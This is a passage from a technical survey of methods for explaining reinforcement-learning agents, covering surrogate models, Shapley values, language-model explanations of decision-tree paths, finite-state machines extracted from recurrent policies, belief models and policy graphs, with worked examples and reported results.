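| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

On the first three tasks, the critic made the surrogate smaller but did not improve its performance. On the walker, the surrogate's return was more than a quarter lower than the agent's, even though the surrogate had over 100 cells, each with a function of 24 inputs.

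A Mountain Car surrogate with only three cells is much easier to read. Here x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and a positive force pushes right.

| Centre (x, v) | Force |
|---|---|
| −0.880, 0.002 | −8.97x + 30.03v − 6.66 |
| −0.573, 0.000 | −1.85x + 39.95v − 1.57 |
| −0.175, 0.044 | 1.00 |

At the centre of the middle cell, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51 and backs up the left slope. When it returns through the same point at a velocity of 0.02, the force is +0.29, which accelerates it to the right. In the last cell, the force pushes the car right.

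The cell boundaries are harder to interpret than the equations. The boundaries depend on the units of the features. Position varies over a much wider numerical range than velocity, so the three cells are nearly parallel bands along the position axis. Measuring velocity in smaller units would give different cells. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries may be too complex to offer much insight.

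### Shapley values

The weights in a linear function show how much each feature affects its output. Shapley values give a similar measure for any model. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its players. For an agent, the features are the players and the policy's output is the earnings.

Suppose a cart-pole agent pushes right with probability 0.9 in a certain state, and only the pole's angle and angular velocity matter. The table shows the average probability of pushing right when some of this information is missing.

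| Known features | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Angle only | 0.7 |
| Angular velocity only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Learning the angle first raises the probability by 0.2, and learning it second raises it by 0.3. The angle's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.25. Learning the angular velocity raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.4, the difference between the agent's output in this state and its average output.

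With n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C of features that excludes i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i.

A network cannot run with missing inputs, so researchers have to define v(C), the policy's output when only the features in C are known. One common definition averages the output over the states that share the known values, weighted by how often the agent visits them. This avoids combinations of features that could never occur. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents were incorrect or incomplete. Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation, since 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Beechey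 and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, call this computation an obstacle to using the explanations and propose a faster approximation.

### From Shapley values to a surrogate

Knowing that the angle contributed 0.25 isn't enough to work out at what angle the agent would switch to pushing left. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue that Shapley values alone do not let people predict an agent's behaviour. Their method, SILVER, uses Shapley values to select the states to which it fits a surrogate. It calculates every feature's Shapley value in each state the agent visits, then groups the states by these values into as many clusters as there are actions. It assumes the agent is undecided in states midway between two clusters, so it looks for such states and fits a linear boundary through them.

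For a cart-pole agent trained with the standard algorithm DQN, the surrogate pushes right whenever

0.5x + 0.69v + 1.09θ + ω + 0.018 ≥ 0

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. This surrogate and those for two other agents, trained with the algorithms PPO and A2C, all earned the maximum of 500. In Mountain Car, two of the three surrogates outscored their agents, so they must have acted differently somewhere.

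The Shapley values add less information here than they may seem to. If the actions are numbered 0 and 1 and the policy is deterministic, the values in each state add up to the chosen action minus the average action. The clusters can therefore largely reproduce the agent's choice of action, which is already in the records. The new information is which states lie between the clusters, and these are not necessarily close to the point where the agent switches actions.

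*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends the method to two Atari games. A network first condenses the screen into 16 features. With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so the distances no longer show which action it belongs to. The extended method therefore queries the agent for its action in each boundary state and fits a tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these actions. A logistic regression converts weighted sums of the features into a probability for each action. Each pair of actions has one boundary state, so there are 36 for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18.

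The two mismatched surrogates mentioned earlier come from these experiments. The surrogate with 82.9% fidelity and a low score was a logistic regression fitted to the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man. The surrogate with 54.7% fidelity was a tree fitted to the DQN agent in Road Runner, and it scored slightly higher than the agent. Comparing the two percentages directly is misleading because Road Runner has twice as many actions. If some of those actions have nearly the same effect, confusing them lowers fidelity without harming play.

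ReShap, a 2026 successor to SILVER, fits the surrogate to every state the agent visits in its recorded episodes, rather than only to selected boundary states. In Ms. Pac-Man, SILVER's 36 boundary states amount to four per action, which is very little data for a model with 16 features. Using every visited state makes ReShap a form of behaviour cloning, so its surrogate is meant to reflect what the agent ordinarily does. The Shapley values still show which features influence the agent, but they are not used to fit the surrogate.

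The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's.

| Game and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
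| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number as if it were a quantity. In Lunar Lander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a state halfway between "left" and "right" gets the main engine. For the DQN agent in the same game, the tree matched 78.0% of the agent's actions and logistic regression matched 73.0%, but the tree earned less than a quarter of the return that logistic regression did. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and fidelity, the share of actions matched, as secondary.

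The A2C agents are missing from the Atari rows because each took the same action in every recorded state, so their trees have a single leaf. *ReShap* calls these cases uninformative, which is true for comparing surrogates, but someone trying to understand an agent would learn from its single leaf that the agent ignores the screen.

The other Atari trees are hard to interpret because a test such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" refers to an unnamed output of the condensing network. Lunar Lander's features are physical quantities. For example, the PPO agent's tree first tests vertical speed. Even there, the printed trees stop at depth three, while the reported scores are for the full trees.

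### Putting a tree's path into words

*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to turn a surrogate into ordinary prose. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the method, which fits a decision tree to the agent with DAgger. To explain an action, the method writes out the tests on the tree's path from the root to the leaf for that action. A language model uses these tests, a description of the task and some examples to write an explanation that includes the agent's likely intent. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing only observed states and actions, but DAgger also has to query the agent in states that the tree reaches.

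The main test is a simulated rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. One version of the engineer explores every room before clearing anything, and another clears rubble as soon as it finds it. Both may move east from the same state, but the first engineer's decision path mostly checks whether rooms are unexplored, while the second's checks for rubble. Comparing these paths can therefore distinguish the two versions even when they take the same action.

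All the agents in these tests followed hand-written policies, so the researchers could check the explanations against the agents' true intentions. In 20 ambiguous states where the engineer or medic was exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time when it had the path. When it had recorded states and actions instead, or no information about behaviour, it never identified the strategy, and wrongly described the agent as clearing rubble or treating victims. When the exploring agent was heading for a more distant goal, explanations based on the path identified the strategy in 90% of cases and the kind of goal in 75%, but the exact goal in only 25%.

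Giving the language model the path also reduced hallucination, in which the model presents invented details as facts. When the model was given recorded states and actions instead, it sometimes invented more than when it was given no information, perhaps because its answers were more cautious when it had less information. In a study with 29 participants, explanations based on the path helped people predict the agent's next move about as well as explanations by a human expert did. But the participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented details, and some preferred explanations that they recognised as wrong about the agent's strategy.

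Readers do not reliably notice invented statements, so it matters which statements the path supports. The examples below could all appear in an explanation of the exploring engineer's move.

| Statement | Support in the path |
|---|---|
| "It moved east, and the room to the east was unexplored" | Direct, if the path tests that room |
| "It ignored the rubble" | Indirect: no test mentions rubble, but the tree may have left one out |
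| "It explores before it clears rubble" | An inference from which tests appear |
| "It is heading for the room in the far corner" | Weak, if the path tests several unexplored rooms |
| "It will go north next" | None, because the next state has its own path |
| "It wants to find the victims quickly" | None: this comes from the task description or the model's general knowledge |

Even the first statement is certain only as a description of the tree. The tree may choose the same action as the agent for a different reason. For example, the power-grid tree seems to have relied on busbar connections, while the agent relied on line loads. Zhang and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees a match with the agent's decision process, but argue that a rough account of its behaviour can still be useful. A program could check the explanation against the path and remove any conditions that the path does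 not contain, but this would not catch a mistaken claim about intent.

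## Agents that remember: finite-state machines and belief models

Most of the surrogates described so far compute an action from the current state alone. That is enough for cart-pole, where four numbers determine what can happen next. But many agents see only part of the state and have to remember the rest.

Suppose an agent enters a corridor and sees either a green or a red light. It walks past three identical stretches of wall to a junction, where it turns left if the light was green and right if it was red. The junction looks the same in both cases. A tree that reads only the current observation must always turn the same way there, so if the two colours are equally common, it turns the wrong way in half of the episodes. More data or a larger tree would not help. The tree's fidelity is still 90%, because it matches the agent's first four decisions every time and the fifth half the time.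 A tree that outputs probabilities would give each turn 50%, making the agent appear to choose at random.

Adding the previous four observations to the tree's inputs would solve this case, but a longer corridor would need more observations. Researchers call such a task a partially observable Markov decision process, and they usually train a recurrent network for it. The network's memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. The network updates this list with each new observation and uses it to compute its action.

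A Moore machine does the same with a finite memory. It consists of a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, a finite set of observation symbols, a transition function that gives the next memory state for each memory state and symbol, and an action for each memory state. This machine describes the agent in the corridor:

| Memory state | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
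| Start | None yet | A after a green light, B after a red light |
| A | Forward | A after a wall, C after the junction |
| B | Forward | B after a wall, D after the junction |
| C | Turn left | Episode ends |
| D | Turn right | Episode ends |

States A and B hold the same action and differ only in what follows them. That difference is the agent's memory of the light.

### Extracting a machine from a network's memory

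Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a trained recurrent network into a Moore machine in five steps:

1. They run the network and record its hidden states, along with the features it computes from each observation.
2. They train two autoencoders, one for the hidden states and one for the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here every number in the code must be −1, 0 or 1, so only a finite number of codes is possible.
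3. They insert both autoencoders into the network, so that memory and observations pass through the codes at every step. If the policy gets worse, they fine-tune the combined network to reproduce the original's action probabilities.
4. They run the combined network, treat each distinct code as a memory state or an observation symbol, and tabulate the transitions that occur.
5. They merge states and symbols to get the smallest equivalent machine.

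A code of eight numbers has 6,561 possible values, but the machine includes only those that turn up when the network runs.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks where they knew the correct machine. The agent has to name which of four modes the environment is in. In "Amnesia", each observation reveals the mode. In "Blind", observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed timetable, so the agent has to count steps. In "Tracker", an observation is informative only when a new mode begins, so the agent has to both remember the mode and count steps. The smallest correct machine has four states for Amnesia and ten each for Blind and Tracker.

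Across four combinations of code lengths per task, the method found the correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. In the remaining case, which used the shortest codes on Tracker, the combined network was 98% accurate and the machine had 50 states instead of ten. Similarly, for a network that had learned to recognise a class of binary strings, short codes gave 96% accuracy and a machine with 115 states, while longer codes gave a perfect machine with four. A large machine can therefore result from small extraction errors rather than a complicated agent.

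The next test used six Atari games. The ranges below cover four combinations of code lengths.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
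| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The machines for Freeway and Bowling have only one observation symbol, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, a pattern that Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it. In Pong, each observation leads to the same memory state regardless of the previous state, so they concluded that the agent doesn't need memory.

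The Breakout machine lost almost half of the score because it never pressed the fire button, which the player must do to continue after clearing the first board. The autoencoders had reconstructed this rare situation poorly.

### When the smallest machine misleads

A follow-up paper, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020), argues that the merging in step 5 hides how the agent makes decisions, because it preserves the machine's outputs regardless of what the states mean. In the smallest Pong machine, for example, frames from quite different moments of the game lead to the same memory state.

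Merging can also change which part of the machine seems to determine the action. Danesh and colleagues call a memory state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states before merging and no decision points, so it played a fixed sequence of actions. After merging, it had 19 states, all of them decision points. One of their Pong machines went from no decision points to three.

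This is probably because the transition table has many gaps. These games were deterministic, so a policy that always picks its favourite action plays the same game every time, and most memory states are followed by only one observation. Two states can be merged if their recorded transitions don't conflict, and with so few transitions there are few conflicts. The merged machine no longer tracks its place in the sequence, so it has to use the observations to find the next action.

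The evidence that the Pong agent needs no memory is therefore weaker than it seemed. A rule that uses only the screen can reproduce the agent's games, but so can a memorised sequence of actions that doesn't depend on the screen. Finding out which the network relies on would require changing the screen without changing the hidden state.

Danesh and colleagues start from the unmerged machine and simplify only the diagram. They draw a long run of states without a decision point as a single arrow, unroll loops that the agent goes through only once, and combine parallel arrows. None of this changes the machine's behaviour, and all the decision points stay visible.

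Danesh and colleagues then test whether each decision point matters, in a step called functional pruning. The algorithm removes one branch, sends the machine down the most frequently used branch instead, and measures the score. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. The researchers note that this preserves the score but not the behaviour, and give the example of a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver does use the temperature, but would do just as well by always taking the same route.

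| Task | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Cart-pole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari agents in the study could be pruned to a fixed sequence of actions without losing points. In Pong, a machine made with longer codes chose between several loops at the start of each round, based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Removing this choice did not change the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pruned machine did just as well without using any observations of the game. A saliency map could still easily lead a viewer to conclude that the agent was avoiding ghosts, because it highlighted places where Pac-Man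 or a ghost might be. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with agents trained with a stronger algorithm.

The control tasks start from random positions, so a fixed sequence of actions would not work. The cart-pole machine mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's angular velocity passes a threshold, and switches back based on both angular velocity and angle. The Lunar Lander machine kept nearly all of its decision points and more than 1,300 states, which is too many to read as a whole.

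These findings show that the Atari agents did not need to respond to the screen in games that never vary, but not how the same networks would react if a game changed. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with some randomness, different episodes went through mostly different memory states. The researchers could not tell whether their method had failed or the networks had stored many separate sequences.

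### Machines fitted to behaviour

Both methods need to read the network's hidden state, modify a copy of the network and run it in a simulator. More recent work fits machines to recorded observations and actions instead. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues do this in two ways. One uses Alergia, an algorithm from the 1990s that arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges those with statistically similar continuations. The other trains a small network whose memory is limited to a chosen number of states.

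In a drone task with 520,000 states, the original recurrent networks succeeded about 61% of the time, and the second method's machines, with three memory states, succeeded 58% of the time. The researchers had an exact model of the task, so they could calculate the machines' success rate instead of estimating it from trial runs. But similar success rates don't show that the machine stores the same information as the network.

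On a harder task, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of the environment, the performance gap between the network and its finite-state surrogate widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues then gave the surrogate a continuous memory, and it matched the network. This suggests that the limit on memory states caused the gap.

Researchers have also applied state machines to agents built on language models, whose records are long lists of commands and replies. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each step to a label such as "search" or "edit" and uses the most recent label as the memory state. On twelve data sets, the resulting machines have only 7 to 43 states. Statistics from these machines can help predict whether a run will fail. As descriptions of memory, though, the machines have the same problem as the tree in the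 corridor, because after a stretch of wall they would be in the same state whichever light came first.

Cho and colleagues' own results show that earlier steps matter. Averaged over five data sets, knowing the last label reduced the uncertainty about the next one from 2.44 bits to 0.93, and the best model that also used earlier steps reduced it to about 0.73. They also report that a single machine could replay every run of four different language models, which they take as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of steps more than the language model does. It also means that replaying an agent's runs is a weak test of whether a machine describes that agent in particular.

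*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies Alergia to an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. Alergia can distinguish histories that end in the same step but lead to different behaviour later. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the replies into categories, and Alergia built a finite-state machine from 20 runs on each computer. On one computer, after finding a weakness, the agent used it immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. To make the machines readable, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut two of them from 57 and 41 states to seven each by keeping mainly the routes to success, so the shorter versions are of little use for understanding how the agent fails.

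### Fitting beliefs

A memory can also take the form of probabilities. A doctor who cannot observe a disease directly might think it 70% likely, and revise that figure after a test. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) presents Interpole, a method that fits such beliefs to a record of decisions. Interpole has been used on human decision-makers, but its only inputs are sequences of actions and observations, so it could also be fitted to a trained agent's logs.

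The belief b(s) is the probability that the decision-maker gives to state s. After action a and observation z, it becomes

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σ b(s) T(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s. T is how likely the decision-maker thinks each change of state is, and O is how likely they think each observation is. The model then gives every action a point μₐ in the space of beliefs and chooses action a with probability proportional to

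exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²)

The action with the closest point is the most likely, and the decision boundary between two actions lies where their points are equally far away. A larger η makes the switch at the boundary more abrupt.

Interpole fits T, O, the starting belief, η and the points together, searching for the values that make the recorded actions and observations most probable. It doesn't require the beliefs to be correct or the actions to be optimal. By contrast, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a state machine that describes the reward and assumes the policy is optimal.

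In a simulated example, a doctor uses a test that gives the wrong result 40% of the time, for both sick and healthy patients. The doctor starts with a 50% belief that a patient is healthy, and declares the patient healthy after two negative results. The correct probability of health at that point is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. But this doctor wrongly believes that the test misses only 20% of sick patients, and so calculates 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²), or 90%. Interpole recovered the 90% threshold. A method that first estimated the test's true accuracy predicted much the same behaviour but put the threshold at about 70%.

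Hüyük and colleagues made this test easier for Interpole by giving it the correct values of T, η and the starting belief. They fixed the starting belief because different combinations of starting belief and O could otherwise explain the data equally well. Even a perfect record of an agent's decisions may therefore be consistent with several accounts of its beliefs.

The real data came from a study of Alzheimer's disease with 1,737 patients. After filtering, 1,626 remained, typically with three visits each, six months apart. The states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and the decision at each visit was whether to order an MRI scan. Interpole predicted these decisions about as well as a recurrent network, but neither did well. Given one visit with a scan and one without, Interpole assigned a higher probability of a scan to the visit that had one about 60% of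 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hüyük and colleagues used the fitted model to audit individual cases. They classed 6.5% of patients as diagnosed late, meaning that no scan was ordered at an earlier visit where the model predicted one was likely, and a later scan raised the model's probability for a diagnosis to at least 90%. They also judged that 19% of scans could not have changed the doctor's belief much, whatever the result. Both figures depend on a model that predicts scans only a little better than chance, so the audit is better suited to picking cases for review than to estimating how often doctors make mistakes.

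Nine clinicians from four countries compared Interpole's output with other displays. All nine preferred a plot of the changing beliefs to a list of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function. They judged which display best expressed a given hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis was true. One clinician disputed the hypothesis in an example where a scan appeared to reveal the patient's impairment. The clinician pointed out that the cognitive score had already shown the impairment and that guidelines recommend scans mainly to rule out other causes. Another objected that the triangular plot puts normal functioning next to dementia, although patients usually pass through mild impairment first.

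Interpole needs no simulator, queries or access to the agent's memory, but researchers have to supply the list of states. If the agent is a neural network, researchers with access to its hidden state could check the fitted beliefs, for instance by testing whether they can predict them from the hidden state. With only a record of behaviour, the beliefs remain one possible explanation of the agent's decisions.

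## Graphs of what the agent does and what happens next

A policy graph shows the situations an agent encounters in a task, what it does in each one and which situation follows. It differs from the finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks, which describe the agent's memory.

A decision tree models P(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Such a tree can predict that a cart-pole agent will push left, but not whether the pole will then recover. Predicting that also takes P(s′|a, s), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Multiplying the two gives the probability of the action and the next state together:

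P(s′, a|s) = P(a|s) × P(s′|a, s)

The first factor describes the agent, and the second describes its environment. Chaining these probabilities from step to step forecasts a whole course of behaviour.

Researchers usually estimate the probabilities by counting. Raw states seldom repeat exactly, so researchers first map them to a finite set of described states, using a function called a discretiser. Each described state becomes a node of the graph, and each edge carries the observed probability of an action and a next state. The simplest version needs only a log of states and actions in their original order, without queries, a simulator or a Q-function.

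### A graph built from ten steps

Suppose a discretiser for cart-pole uses two predicates: whether the pole leans right or left, and whether it is swinging right or left. A pole that leans right is "falling right" if it is swinging right and "recovering from the right" if it is swinging left. "Falling left" and "recovering from the left" are the mirror images. The table shows a log of ten consecutive steps, sorted by state. Each row forms one edge of the graph.

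| State | Action | Next state | Steps in the log | P(s′, a\|s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling right | Right | Falling right | 1 | 1/3 |
| Falling right | Right | Recovering from the right | 2, 8 | 2/3 |
| Recovering from the right | Left | Recovering from the right | 3 | 1/3 |
| Recovering from the right | Left | Falling left | 4 | 1/3 |
| Recovering from the right | Right | Falling left | 9 | 1/3 |
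| Falling left | Left | Falling left | 5 | 1/3 |
| Falling left | Left | Recovering from the left | 6, 10 | 2/3 |
| Recovering from the left | Right | Falling right | 7 | 1 |

In 2017 Hayes and Shah published a way to answer three kinds of question from such a record. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) phrases them as "When do you do a?", "What will you do when X is given?" and "Why did you do a in state s?"

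To answer "When do you push left?", the method collects the nodes where pushing left is the most probable action, which are "falling left" and "recovering from the right". The pole is swinging left in both of these nodes but not in the other two, so the answer shortens to "when the pole is swinging left". Hayes and Shah automate this step with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which searches for the shortest logical expression that is true in the chosen states and no others.

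The question "What will you do when the pole leans right?" concerns two nodes, each visited three times. The agent pushed right on four of the six visits and left on the other two, so the answer is "push right", with a probability of 67%.

Suppose somebody asks "Why did you push left here?" while the pole is recovering from the right. The method looks for the most similar node where the agent usually does something else. The "falling right" node differs in only one predicate, so the answer is that the pole is swinging left and not right. This difference between two descriptions doesn't prove that the network responds to the swing. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also point out that all three answers concern only the immediate choice, not any longer-term goal.

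The graph can also produce forecasts. If the pole is falling right, the probability that it will be falling left two steps later is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In the log this happened in only one case out of three. With so few cases, the gap could come from chance or from the Markov assumption that what follows "recovering from the right" does not depend on how the pole got there. That assumption holds for the four exact numbers that describe cart-pole's state, but it may not hold for a description that groups fast and slow swings together.

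Logs rarely contain every state that a discretiser can describe. Suppose the description also included whether the cart is near the edge of the track, and it was never near the edge in the ten steps. The graph would then have no node for a pole falling to the right with the cart near the edge. For a state with no node, *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) uses the most similar node in the graph. Here that would be the node for a pole falling to the right with the cart away from the edge, and the answer would be "push right". This is a guess, since the agent may have learned to act differently near the edge.

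Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recorded an agent's behaviour in a state that was missing from the graph. In a cooking game, the agent was carrying soup next to the delivery point, with an onion on the counter in front of it. It kept alternating between trying to interact with the onion and turning to face another way. A lookup based on similar states could easily miss this behaviour.

### Choosing the described states

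One early approach took the discretiser from the agent's own network. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied agents that play Atari games from screen images. Grouping screens by appearance works badly because a few pixels can change which action is right. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine that surfaces refills its air if it has collected a diver and loses a life if it hasn't. Zahavy and colleagues instead grouped states by the 512 values in the network's last hidden layer, expecting these values to be similar for situations that the agent treats alike.

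Ordinary k-means clustering assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Zahavy and colleagues also take into account the points just before and after it in the game, which keeps stretches of play together. The edges in their graph represent "skills", meaning whatever the agent does between entering one cluster and reaching the next. Because a skill is defined partly by where it ends, it always succeeds, and the model attributes every edge probability to the agent's choice. In a game with randomness, an edge's probability could therefore reflect luck as much as the agent's decisions.

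Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, drew such graphs for Breakout and Pac-Man, using 120,000 game states and 20 clusters for each. They interpreted each cluster by looking at its average screen. In Breakout, a cluster with one main exit showed the agent carving a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Clusters with many exits had more confusing average screens. They ran the clustering for 160 iterations and kept the result with the most predictable transitions, so the graphs are tidy partly because of this selection. They also compared the network's value for each cluster with the value calculated from the graph. This tests the graph's rewards and transitions, but not whether viewers interpret the average screens correctly.

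Hayes and Shah have people make this choice by writing the predicates by hand. The method doesn't require access to the network, and every node has a readable description from the start. But as with the warehouse rules, the graph cannot show a distinction unless someone has written a predicate for it.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, select the distinctions automatically, using the agent's value function. Their method, which produces an "abstract policy graph", has four steps:

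1. It takes recorded transitions and discards any in which the action differs from the one the current policy would take.
2. It sorts the rest into groups by action.
3. In each group it measures how much every true-or-false feature matters to the value. It splits the group with the most important feature into states where that feature is true and states where it is false, and repeats this until no feature matters more than a set threshold.
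4. It makes each group a node, and sets the probability of an edge to the share of the group's transitions that lead to the other group.

The importance of a feature in step 3 is

(q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group in which the feature is false and true, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. Suppose the cart is near the edge in 20% of a group's states, which have an average value of 50, while the other states average 90. The importance is 40 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 16. Because the measure uses averages, it can miss two features that matter only in combination, the same weakness that CART has on the exclusive-or task.

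Topin and Veloso tested the method on a production task in which an agent makes items, using up some to make others. Each additional item doubles the number of states, which ranged from 32 to over a billion in their tests, but the number of nodes in the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items. In one graph, the agent made the final item whenever it had items 2 and 3, the ingredients it required. The graphs predicted future actions reliably when every action had a certain outcome, but accuracy fell gradually with each further step when some outcomes were uncertain. The test favoured compact graphs because all the features were true-or-false and the policies came from an exact planning algorithm instead of a neural network.

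Two states with the same action and value can still lead to different places. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, therefore grow a decision tree that groups states by three things at once: the action, the value and the change in the state over the next step. They estimate the value from the rewards that follow each state in the log, so the method needs no access to the agent. The tree chooses each split to maximise

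θ₁Q₁/I₁ + θ₂Q₂/I₂ + θ₃Q₃/I₃

where the three terms stand for action, value and change. Each Q is how much the split reduces the variation in that quantity, each I is its variation in the whole data set, and the weights θ set the priorities. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, this is an ordinary tree fitted to the agent's actions. In a simple driving task, large trees with equal weights predicted actions and changes almost as well as specialised trees did, but they were clearly worse at predicting value.

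The tree's leaves are the graph's nodes. TripleTree counts visits to a leaf instead of single steps. In the ten-step log, the pole was falling right on two visits, which lasted two steps and one step. Both ended in recovery, so TripleTree would give the transition from falling right to recovery a probability of 1 and an average duration of 1.5 steps.

Bewley and Lawry applied the method to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft and had the highest score in a public collection of trained agents. A tree with 450 leaves showed that the agent's behavior was lopsided, and that it got more reward when it came in from the left. From the right, it took a wider route and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground. It also tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt to one side but not to the other.

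Part of this evidence comes from simulated paths. The method finds the most probable sequence of leaves between a start and an end, then fits a path to the directions of change stored in those leaves. The agent may never have flown such a path, so a developer would need to confirm the overshoot by running the agent.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, present CAPS, which forms the nodes first and describes them afterwards. It needs fewer than 500 recorded steps. The clustering algorithm scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to separate the two kinds, so that the recorded states collect in dense clusters. Cutting the tree at a lower height merges clusters, which lets users choose how detailed a graph they want. By default, CAPS uses the height that minimises

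value error + average action entropy + λ × number of nodes

Value error is the gap between a node's average value and the value implied by the nodes that follow it. Action entropy measures how unpredictable the action is, and λ sets the penalty on size.

In CAPS, users supply predicates for the labels, and a predicate enters a node's label if it holds in a large enough share of the node's states. A label can therefore be false for a minority of those states. Hayes and Shah's method includes only predicates that hold in all of a node's states, so a single exception can remove one. It produced no label for one cart-pole node, which CAPS labelled as a pole standing up, a cart moving left or right, and a cart on the left or in the middle. "Moving left or right" excludes almost nothing, so that part of the label adds little information.

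On four of five tasks, CAPS graphs matched the agent's actions about as often as, or more often than, graphs made with the methods of Zahavy and colleagues and of Topin and Veloso. CAPS also highlights some nodes as critical. For agents that sample their actions from a distribution, these are the nodes with the lowest action entropy. Low entropy means that the agent strongly prefers certain actions, but the choice may not matter much. The log-probabilities that VIPER uses for such agents have the same limitation.

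### Turning the graph back into a policy

An explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong about the agent, so Climent and colleagues test each graph by using it as a surrogate policy. At every step, the discretiser finds the node for the current state, and the surrogate takes the action the agent took most often there. If the description of the state leaves out something the agent needs, the surrogate should perform worse than the agent.

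Climent and colleagues started with ten predicates for cart-pole, such as "pole falling left" and "cart near the middle". The resulting surrogate often let the pole fall or ran off the track. They concluded that the predicates could not describe a pole that is tilted but stable because the cart is moving. They added two predicates for a pole "stuck" to the left or right, and the surrogate then worked.

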